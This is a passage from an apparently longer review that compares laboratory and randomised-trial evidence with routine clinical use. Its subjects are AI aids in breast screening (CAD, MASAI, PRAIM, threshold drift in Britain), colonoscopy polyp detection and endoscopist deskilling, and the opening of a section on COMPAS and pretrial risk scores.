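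Most of this apparently huge laboratory effect probably comes from the choice of images, which were harder to read than those in an ordinary day's work. The researchers also looked up how radiologists, mostly different ones, had originally read the test images in the clinic. Sensitivity was about the same in both settings (72–83% on the various test sets and 73–83% in the clinic). Specificity was higher on the test, at 62–69% compared with 47–62%, but the 69% was measured against a different standard, an expert panel's opinion of which women needed recall.

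Radiologists' test scores were a poor guide to their performance in practice. The correlation between their rank on the test and their rank in practice was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For sensitivity, it reached 0.46 on test sets with fewer, harder-to-see cancers when answers were scored against the expert panel's opinion.

Chance would keep these correlations low even if radiologists' skill never changed. The radiologists had read an average of only 26 mammograms with cancer in the previous three years, so a measured sensitivity of 87% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. On a test with 15 cancers, the margin is more than 20 points. An experiment with enough readers can average out much of this noise, but a hospital could not safely use such a test to pick its best radiologist.

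### Enriched sets and rare cancers

Test sets enriched with cancers spare readers thousands of healthy mammograms, but they make a flagged image more likely to show cancer than it would be in screening. The table shows the results for 10,000 women when a reader has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 92%, which are close to the averages in American practice.

| Women with cancer | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | Share of flagged women who have cancer |
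|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (half) | 4,250 | 400 | 91% |
| 1,000 (one in ten) | 850 | 720 | 54% |
| 60 (six per 1,000) | 51 | 795 | 6% |

The reader is equally accurate in every row. In the last row, healthy women are so numerous that the 8% the reader flags by mistake far outnumber the cancers. A radiologist's recalls are therefore usually wrong in ordinary screening, but nearly always right on a test set that is half cancers.

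People may also read mammograms differently when they expect few cancers, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Miglioretti and colleagues describe an experiment by Evans and colleagues, who added 100 cancer cases to radiologists' clinical work slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Six radiologists missed 30% of these cases in clinical work and 12% when the same cases made up half of a test set. The setting changed along with the prevalence, so either could have caused the difference.

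An experiment by Gur and colleagues with chest images seems to contradict this. Fourteen radiologists read sets with five levels of disease prevalence, and their AUC did not change. But the AUC does not depend on the threshold a reader uses to call an image suspicious. The two results are compatible if low prevalence mainly makes readers demand stronger evidence before recalling anyone. They would then miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, while the AUC could stay the same.

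### Detection software in the United States

Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs mark places on a mammogram that may show cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, and it was costing the country more than $400 million a year.

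Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, tested whether computer-aided detection was worth the money. They collected 625,625 mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009, and used cancer registries to identify which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
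|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The study was not randomised, so clinics with CAD might have differed from the others in ways that hid a benefit. But the women screened with and without CAD were similar in age, family history and breast density, and the researchers adjusted for several differences. They also excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD, in case radiologists needed time to learn it, and still found no benefit.

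CAD may even have done harm. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup, but it has a plausible explanation. In an earlier reader study that they cite, radiologists were less likely to judge certain visible abnormalities suspicious when CAD had not marked them. The absence of a CAD mark is poor evidence that an area is safe, so radiologists who rely on it may miss cancers.

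According to Lehman and colleagues, the early studies in favour of CAD measured how many known cancers the programs marked on selected mammograms. The programs marked many of these cancers, but also a great deal of healthy tissue. On the most optimistic view, CAD would help a radiologist find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women. To find it, the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks, or two to four per woman, and anyone who does this all day learns that the marks are nearly always wrong.

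The misleading evidence came from one type of laboratory study, which tested the program without a reader. When researchers on a large American imaging trial had radiologists read stored digital mammograms with and without CAD, the marks had no effect on the radiologists' readings, which agrees with what happened in practice. An experiment with radiologists would have been a better basis for the payment decision.

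### Deep-learning systems on stored images

Engineers chose the features that older CAD programs looked for. Newer deep-learning systems learn these features from large collections of mammograms with known outcomes. In one reader study described in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, such a system raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%.

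The systems can also read mammograms without a radiologist. According to *ESR Essentials*, they clearly outperformed radiologists in reader studies, with a pooled AUC of 0.87 compared with 0.81. But when researchers compared the systems with the original clinical readings of consecutive women in screening programmes, they performed about equally well.

In their meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) tested whether enriched sets made the software look better than it was. Fourteen of their studies, with about 1.2 million mammograms in total, reported an AUC for AI working alone. Ciurescu and colleagues had expected a difference, but the average AUC was 0.891 in the five studies with enriched sets and 0.889 in the nine with consecutive women (p = 0.94).

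The result makes sense, because adding cancers to a set changes the AUC only if those cancers are unusually easy or hard to tell from healthy tissue. Software with fixed settings also scores a mammogram the same way however common cancer is in the set. But with only five enriched studies, a modest difference could have been missed.

If the software scores about the same in both kinds of study, it may lead in reader studies because radiologists do worse there, as Gur and colleagues found. The difference could also arise because clinical records favour radiologists. Doctors investigate the women whom radiologists recall, so a cancer that only the software would have flagged may never be recorded. Both explanations could be true, and either would make laboratory comparisons a poor guide to what happens when a screening programme replaces radiologists with AI.

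Accuracy also varied widely between studies. Ciurescu and colleagues calculated that the AUC in a new setting could plausibly fall between 0.73 and 0.96. Neither enrichment nor the year of publication explained the variation.

### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence on screening with AI comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's national programme. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) ranks it with trials of AI in colonoscopy as the best evidence that such systems improve diagnosis. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support.

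In the MASAI trial, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial therefore changed both how many radiologists read a mammogram and what they saw, and it cannot separate the two effects.

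In an early analysis of 80,033 women, more cancers were detected in the AI group, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The difference was clearer in the full trial, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results on interval cancers in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
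|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, a difference of roughly ten women between two groups of about 53,000. This difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%, which they narrowly did. The trial shows that AI saved time without causing many more cancers to be missed, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

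The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful reading. The figures in the table fit the formula

sensitivity = cancers detected / (cancers detected + interval cancers).

With AI this gives 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If AI had not reduced interval cancers, the result would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or about 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, which raise the result whether or not finding them early benefited the women.

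In MASAI, radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening round. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening. Some might never have caused harm, in which case the women had unnecessary treatment. Sánchez points out that MASAI did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

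In an earlier study, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on stored previous mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. According to Ciurescu and colleagues, the study estimated that AI could cut interval cancers by 19% if it flagged 10% of all women, or by 11% if it flagged 4%. The 12% fall in MASAI is close to the lower estimate, but the trial's margin of error is too wide to confirm either.

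Ciurescu and colleagues wrote that interval-cancer results were "still awaited". This was out of date when their review appeared in September 2026, because they had searched only for work published through 2025. They were right that results on deaths are still to come.

Sánchez also describes experiments in which radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. These results do not conflict with MASAI, because the experiments measure the harm from each error, while the net effect in a screening programme also depends on how often the software is wrong and how often it helps.

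### Voluntary use in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of about 463,000 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites in the German screening programme. The radiologists could choose for each mammogram whether to use AI.

The software labelled the least suspicious mammograms, more than half of the total, as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%, which the radiologist read without help. An alert appeared only if the radiologist had judged one of these mammograms normal.

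Radiologists therefore saw alerts in only 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group, and changed their minds in 1,077 of them. Those changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts. For the older CAD programs, the optimistic estimate was one extra cancer for thousands of false marks. Radiologists have far more reason to take the newer alerts seriously, which may explain much of the difference in results.

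After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled slightly fewer women when using AI. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancers alone was not statistically significant.

The adjustment matters a great deal here, because the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, an increase of only about 8%. Some radiologists habitually used the AI software to read the mammograms it labelled normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. As a result, the group without AI contained more of the suspicious cases. The radiologists switched because the AI software could not enlarge all four images at once for much of the study, and because it was hard to share notes with colleagues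 who used a different program.

Eisemann and colleagues learned about this from conversations with radiologists while the study was running, and had to replace their planned analysis. The new analysis gave the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given the readers and whether the software had labelled the image normal. When they tested the method on a made-up intervention that could have no effect, it found almost none. The adjusted figure is probably nearer the truth than the raw one, but it is less certain than a result from a randomised trial. A laboratory study would not have revealed the problem, because everyone would have used the assigned software.

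PRAIM also shows how hard it is to measure reliance in ordinary work. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, and only years of follow-up will show how many of the women involved had cancer. They also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the software had labelled normal, so they did not always accept that label.

They also read much faster than people do in experiments, averaging 39 seconds for mammograms labelled normal and 67 seconds for the others. In the reader study cited in *ESR Essentials*, radiologists took about two and a half minutes per case, with or without AI.

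### A new threshold in Britain

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a British team tested Google's AI system, first on stored mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services and then on new mammograms as they arrived. On the stored images, the system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist or other reader to see each image. Its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2% for the first reader.

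These sensitivities look low compared with the American and Swedish ones because the researchers counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months, including those found at the next screening. Many of the later cancers may have been invisible at the original screening. When the researchers counted only the cancers found at that screening, the system's sensitivity was 91.3%. Comparing sensitivities from different countries is therefore misleading unless the follow-up was the same.

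The team then connected the system to two services with 12 sites in London, from November 2023 to February 2024. It processed mammograms from 9,266 women as they came in, but the staff never saw its output. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 6.5% on the stored images. The first human readers at the two services recalled 3.8% and 5.3%, respectively.

The system told cancers from healthy breasts as well on the new images as on the stored ones, with an AUC for individual breasts of 0.98 on both when the researchers defined cancers in the same way. The problem was the threshold, the score above which the system recommends recall. If scores drift upwards for everyone, cancers still rank above healthy breasts, but many more healthy women score above the threshold.

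The researchers had set the threshold with images from around 2016, and the clinics had since acquired newer mammography machines. A difference between machines was already apparent in the stored images, where the system had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on one newer model, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor. Human readers had also begun to recall a smaller share of women, and the mix of women varied from week to week.

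After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the share of women flagged fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second. First readers recalled 4.7% at both. The team had aimed to keep the system within two percentage points of the first reader, so the change met the target at the first service but fell well short at the second. Nobody acted on the output, so the trial run could not show how staff would have responded to so many false alarms. There were only 73 cancers in the whole period, too few to establish much about accuracy.

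Other British clinics have had a worse version of the same problem. In a regional programme that Ciurescu and colleagues describe, an AI system flagged 48.3% of women at its manufacturer's recommended threshold. Local adjustment reduced this to 13.0%, but the figure roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines.

The AI systems also change. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, on Norwegian mammograms, version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. A programme that used MASAI's rules with the newer version would probably send more of the detectable cancers to two radiologists, but the trial's results would no longer apply exactly.

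## Polyp detection in trials and in routine colonoscopy

Much of the early evidence on mammography software came from stored images, but researchers soon tested colonoscopy software in randomised trials, where specialists examined real patients and removed the polyps they found. When hospitals began using the software in routine work, the benefit was often much smaller than in these trials. Results can therefore differ between a controlled trial and ordinary practice, even when the trial has the right participants and real consequences.

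### What the software does and how researchers score it

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large intestine, then slowly pulls it back while watching the lining on a screen. The aim is to find and remove small growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer.

Doctors miss many polyps during colonoscopy. Across studies in which patients had two colonoscopies in a row, the first missed 26% of adenomas, according to *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025). A colonoscopy produces about 50,000 video frames, and a polyp may be recognisable in only a few of them, according to *Efficacy of Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia in a Randomized Trial* (Repici, Badalamenti and colleagues, 2020).

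The program tested was GI Genius, which analyses colonoscopy video as it arrives and draws a green box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. On recorded videos, the program detected 99.7% of polyps and wrongly marked 0.9% of frames. At that rate, a whole colonoscopy would have about 450 frames with a false box, or 15 to 18 seconds in total.

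The software can only mark what the camera shows. A polyp behind a fold stays hidden unless the doctor moves the camera to expose it. Finding polyps therefore takes two skills, exposing the lining and recognising what is on it, and the software helps directly only with the second.

The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma that a pathologist then confirms. It doesn't measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many of the other patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed. The rate also depends on the patients, since older people and men have more adenomas. A second adenoma in the same patient does not raise the rate, so researchers often also report the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy.

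Spadaccini and colleagues describe a study of 136 doctors whose detection rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Each extra percentage point was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer after the colonoscopy. But doctors with high rates may be more thorough in every way. If a program raises the rate mainly by finding more tiny adenomas, it may prevent fewer cancers than one would expect from this figure.

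### Results in randomised trials

Repici and colleagues randomly assigned 685 patients at three Italian centres to a colonoscopy with or without GI Genius. Six doctors did all the examinations, and each had already done more than 2,000 screening colonoscopies. They found an adenoma or cancer in 187 of 341 patients with the software (54.8%) and in 139 of 344 without it (40.4%).

A gain of 14 points is unusually large. In 2024, Soleymanjahi and colleagues combined 44 randomised trials and found an average increase from 36.7% to 44.7%. Spadaccini and colleagues report that 40 of the 44 trials favoured the software. In trials that examined each patient twice, the share of adenomas that doctors missed the first time fell from 35.3% to 16.1% with the software.

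Most of the extra adenomas were small. Repici and colleagues found no difference in the share of patients whose largest adenoma measured 10 mm or more. In the 44 trials, doctors found an average of 0.16 advanced adenomas (those that are large or look more like cancer under the microscope) per colonoscopy with the software and 0.15 without it. Even if the trials' detection results are correct, they do not show that the software prevents cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT-Positive Colonoscopy* (2026) points to large ongoing studies, such as ACCEPT, for evidence on cancers and deaths.

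### Results in routine use

Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, tested GI Genius in routine practice at Stanford, in the health system's largest outpatient unit, for three months in 2022. The doctors had the standard training and could decide each time whether to switch it on. The researchers did not share their expectations about the result with the doctors.

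The doctors used the software in 97.2% of eligible colonoscopies. In the 619 screening and follow-up examinations that the researchers analysed, the detection rate was 40.1%, compared with 41.8% in the same number of earlier examinations by the same doctors. The rate also stayed about the same at five other units that did not have it.

Ladabaum and colleagues wrote that their results "contrast sharply" with those of the trials, which is only partly true. Their main analysis adjusted for changes at the other units and for differences between patients. The starting rate was 41.8%, and the margin of error around the estimated change allows for a new rate anywhere from about 37% to about 53%. That range excludes a gain as large as Repici's but includes the eight-point average gain in the 44 trials.

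Rex, in *Another Real-World U.S. Trial of Computer-Aided Detection Fails To Impress*, reports that the 23 doctors at a referral centre in Texas switched the software on in only 52.1% of cases. Before it arrived, 62.5% of those surveyed thought it would improve detection, and afterwards 23.5% did. Most complained of false alarms. With the software on, they found 1.27 adenomas per screening or follow-up colonoscopy, compared with 1.17 before, a difference that was not statistically significant.

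Two reviews pooled non-randomised studies like these. Patel and colleagues combined eight, with 9,782 patients, and found a detection rate of 44% with the software and 38% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and they concluded that the software did not improve detection, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Falls Short in Real-World Practice*. The result is better described as uncertain, because the six-point difference is close to the trials' average of eight. More worryingly, a third of the studies favoured colonoscopy without the software, whereas no trial in an earlier review of randomised trials did.

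*Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy in Real-World Clinical Practice* (Wei, Fay and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 studies with 11,660 patients and reported detection rates of 36.3% with the software and 35.8% without it. The difference is this small because these rates simply add all the patients together, and more than a third of them were in one Israeli study, where the rate was 30.3% with the software and 35.2% without it. Using a method that gives large studies less influence, Wei and colleagues found that the rate was 13% higher in relative terms with the software (margin of error 1% to 28%), compared with 21% higher in the 44 trials.

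The gap is clearer for GI Genius alone. In four of the studies in Wei's review, the detection rate with GI Genius was 4% lower in relative terms (from 15% lower to 7% higher). *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (2026), which pools 48 randomised trials of various products, reports a 15% gain with GI Genius (from 8% to 22%). The ranges do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

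Bias could still explain this result. Ten of the 12 studies in Wei's review compared patients only with earlier patients at the same site. If the later patients were younger, or fewer had symptoms, the detection rate could fall even if the software worked well. A clinic may also have changed its staff or equipment between the two periods. Such changes can make the software look better or worse than it is. Patel and colleagues acknowledged that a fair comparison needs adenomas to be equally common in both groups. Random assignment solves this problem, so randomised trials in ordinary clinics are the best test.

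### Randomised trials in ordinary clinics

*A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (Maas, Rath and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at five German practices, where more than 94% of patients came for screening or follow-up. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of four Taiwanese hospitals whose doctors already had high detection rates.

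| Trial | Patients | With software | Without software | Difference in points (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repici and colleagues | 685 | 54.8% | 40.4% | 14.4 (7.0 to 21.8) |
| Maas and colleagues | 497 | 38.4% | 37.7% | 0.7 (−7.8 to 9.2) |
| Lux and colleagues | 914 | 34.5% | 32.9% | 1.6 (−4.5 to 7.7) |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1,356 | 58.5% | 53.3% | 5.2 (−0.1 to 10.5) |

The margins of error in the first two rows are calculated from the trials' percentages and patient numbers. All three later trials found gains smaller than the eight-point average, and none was statistically significant. But each trial's results are compatible with a gain of several points. Lux and colleagues designed their trial to detect a nine-point difference, and estimated that they would have needed more than 6,000 patients in each group to confirm the small difference they observed. They also used their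 own program, EndoMind, although it had performed about as well as commercial products on a shared set of test data.

Other trials in routine practice may be more favourable, so the software may still help outside specially controlled trials. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites COLO-DETECT, a pragmatic trial of GI Genius, among the randomised trials that led people to expect higher detection rates.

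In Taiwan, doctors found more adenomas with the software, 1.41 per colonoscopy compared with 1.20 without it. The increase was mainly in adenomas of 5 mm or less. Under American guidelines, 10.4% of patients in the software group and 7.2% in the other group would have been advised to have a follow-up within three to five years. The software therefore creates extra work for clinics, and nobody yet knows whether patients benefit.

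### The effect of being observed

Doctors in a trial know that researchers are counting the adenomas they find. People often work differently when they know someone is observing them, an effect called the Hawthorne effect. Lux and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors spent longer inspecting the lining, and found more adenomas, when they knew someone was timing them.

Being observed cannot by itself explain why the software did well in trials, because researchers observed both groups. Doctors would also have to have tried harder when the software was on. That is possible, since they always knew whether it was on and some of them had co-written the studies. Ladabaum and colleagues suggest that the software may have encouraged trial doctors to expose more of the lining or to examine possible polyps more carefully. If so, doctors in Repici's trial did this without taking more time,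 since inspection took an average of 417 seconds with the software and 435 without it.

A study by Sinonquel and colleagues, which Spadaccini and colleagues describe, tried to remove this influence by having a second observer watch the software's output while the doctor worked without seeing it. The software would have raised the detection rate by only 1.1 percentage points. This suggests that doctors rarely overlook a patient's only adenoma when it is on the screen, and that much of the gain in other trials came from changes in how doctors worked. But if the doctors knew about the second observer, they may have been more attentive than usual, which would make 1.1 points an underestimate.

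### What the Stanford doctors thought

In *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial* (Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues, 2024), researchers asked the Stanford doctors why the software had not helped. Of the 24 doctors, 22 answered a survey before they learned the trial's result and 21 answered another afterwards. The researchers also interviewed 11 of the doctors.

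After using the software, 90% of the doctors were enthusiastic about AI in their field and 72% wanted this program for all their colonoscopies, so lack of enthusiasm does not explain why the group's detection rate did not rise. The doctors' impressions were also a poor substitute for measuring their performance. Before they knew the result, 38% believed that the software had improved their own detection rate, and most were surprised to learn that the group's rate had not risen.

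The second survey offered them several possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Doctors who agreed |
|---|---|
| The software found few polyps that doctors would have missed | 62% |
| The green box appeared so often that doctors ignored it | 33% |
| Doctors relied on the software and took less care to expose the lining | 29% |
| The result was due to chance | 24% |
| Doctors nearly always judged the marked bumps not to be polyps | 19% |

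Some doctors seem to have found the alerts a nuisance. They complained most often about false boxes, for example around bubbles, and 12 doctors had turned off the sound that came with the box. Watkins and colleagues think doctors would still have noticed the box but may have dismissed some correct alerts too quickly. Nobody recorded what the doctors did after each alert, so the study cannot show how often this happened.

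The doctors with the highest detection rates were the most likely to suspect that colleagues had taken less care to expose the lining. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used detection software, which might mean they were waiting for a box to appear instead of searching. But 48% of the Stanford doctors said the software made them focus more on exposing the lining. Examinations took about as long as before, and the researchers did not measure how much of the lining the doctors exposed.

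Some doctors enjoyed competing to spot a polyp before the software did. This could raise the detection rate even if the software itself found nothing, and the effect might wear off once the software was no longer new.

Doctors' freedom to leave the software off explains little of the gap between trials and routine colonoscopy. Doctors in Texas left it off about half the time, but detection did not increase significantly even when it was on. The gap also appeared at Stanford, where doctors used the software nearly every time.

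### Experience, baseline rates and patients

Trials often chose experienced doctors, but this should have made the software look less useful. In the Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues, seven inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had GI Genius and 39.5% while they used it. For six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3% and 26.7%. In Taiwan, the software raised junior doctors' detection rate from 47.9% to 58.0%, while senior doctors' gain was not statistically significant. In Germany, the doctors with the lowest rates seemed to gain most, but there were only four of them and the difference could be due to chance.

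Selecting enthusiastic doctors could have the opposite effect. Lux and colleagues regard doctors' motivation to take part as a possible source of bias. But the Stanford doctors were also enthusiastic, and they did no better.

Doctors who already find most adenomas have little room to improve. Spadaccini and colleagues cite an analysis of 23 trials that attributes much of the variation in results to differences in baseline detection rates and inspection times. But baseline detection rates do not explain why Stanford's results differed from Repici's. The rate without the software was about 40% in both studies, and even the third of Stanford doctors with the lowest rates did not clearly improve.

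The patients differed more. Fewer than half of the patients in Repici's trial came for screening or follow-up, and 30% had tested positive for blood in their stool, which makes adenomas more likely. The Stanford analysis covered only screening and follow-up. Software may help more when there are more adenomas to find. In Taiwan, the detection rate among patients with a positive stool test was 65.3% with the software and 57.4% without it, while the other groups showed no significant difference. But this analysis was exploratory, and Spadaccini and colleagues mention other research that found no significant gain in such patients.

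### Detection rates without the software

Doctors who get used to the software might also become worse at finding polyps without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres taking part in ACCEPT. After the centres introduced the software in late 2021, they used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with colonoscopies done without it in the three months after.

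The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). All 19 doctors were experienced, averaging almost 28 years in practice. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. A decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the doctors seem to have missed mainly less dangerous adenomas.

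Sánchez notes that seasonal or other changes over time, or changes in the patients, could also explain the decline. Even if the software caused it, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, and the doctors may have paid less attention on days without the software. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the decline more favourably, suggesting that doctors who rely on software for one part of a task may practise it less and concentrate on other parts, such as exposing the lining. They recommend regular practice with the software off so that doctors can still manage without it.

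Pedersen and colleagues found no such decline in Norway. The 13 doctors in their study did 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the period and 27.2% after. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but adjusting for which doctor did each colonoscopy removed most of this increase. The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest initial rates did few colonoscopies in the last period, which raised the group's rate.

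The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software, while the Polish doctors still had it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Their measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in detecting them. In a three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues, detection without the software also held steady, which the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls "a reassuring signal". But doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss.

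The software might even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had learned with it had better results in later colonoscopies, although the study included only six doctors.

A decline in unaided detection would also affect how the randomised trials should be interpreted. The same doctors usually examine both groups, so if using the software makes them less careful without it, detection falls in the comparison group and the software seems more useful than it is. Budzyń and colleagues raised this possibility in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents. A six-point fall would account for most of the average eight-point gain. Hsu and colleagues looked for such a decline in a trial in Taiwan, but detection without the software was 52.9% in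 the first half of the trial and 53.7% in the second.

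## Pretrial risk scores with online participants and with judges

It is hard to measure whether software improves judges' decisions, because a judge who sets bail that a defendant cannot pay never learns how that person would have behaved if released. A doctor who removes a polyp, by contrast, can soon learn from a pathologist whether it was an adenoma. Even so, predicting crime is one of the most common tasks in laboratory studies of AI advice, and researchers have also studied several courts that use such software.

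### What the scores predict

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home until the case ends, and on what conditions. The defendant has not been convicted, so the judge is supposed to avoid jail unless the risks are high enough. The main risks are that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime in the meantime. A pretrial risk score estimates these risks from the records of past defendants.

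One of the best-known pretrial risk scores is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). More than 40 jurisdictions have adopted it, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. It is a simple formula that adds up points for a person's age and criminal record, including earlier convictions and missed court dates. It does not use race or sex. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for each of the two main risks and a yes/no warning about violent crime. Local rules then turn these into a recommendation, such as cash bail.

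Laboratory studies more often use COMPAS, the commercial score that ProPublica investigated in 2016. The journalists examined the scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a misleadingly high score, as the article *Algorithmic fairness* recounts. The data they released also suited experiments well, because each defendant can be described in a few lines that anyone can understand, and the records show whether police arrested that person again within two years.

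A bail judge needs to know whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble until the case ends, which is not quite the same thing.

### Online participants against COMPAS

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested whether ordinary people could predict rearrest as well as COMPAS. They used the records of 1,000 of the Broward defendants because ProPublica had already published the data, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Each of 400 people recruited through Mechanical Turk read 50 short descriptions giving a defendant's age, sex, current charge and earlier offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, learned immediately whether they were right, and earned money for accuracy.

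Online participants correctly predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again 62% of the time. When the researchers pooled the answers about each defendant, accuracy rose to 67%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Neither the people nor the software did very well, since 48% of the defendants were arrested again and always predicting "no" would have been right 52% of the time. Because a judge decides alone, 62% is the fairer figure to compare with COMPAS.

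Dressel concluded that the entire use of such instruments in courts "should be called into question". But the participants never saw a COMPAS score, so the experiment could compare people with the software but could not show whether the software would have helped them.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the original study's design had made the task easier than a judge's. They repeated the study with 645 online participants and four sets of defendants. Under the original conditions they got almost the same result, with participants right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. They then asked about arrests for violent crime, which were much rarer, at 11%. COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and only 60% without it, although the researchers had told them repeatedly how rare such arrests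 were.

Always predicting "no" would also have scored 89%, so a better test is whether people and software can rank defendants by risk. In one set, participants received no feedback but read ten extra facts about each defendant, including employment and drug use. The half they ranked as riskiest included 58% of the defendants who later returned to prison, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. The half that an existing risk score ranked as riskiest included 74%.

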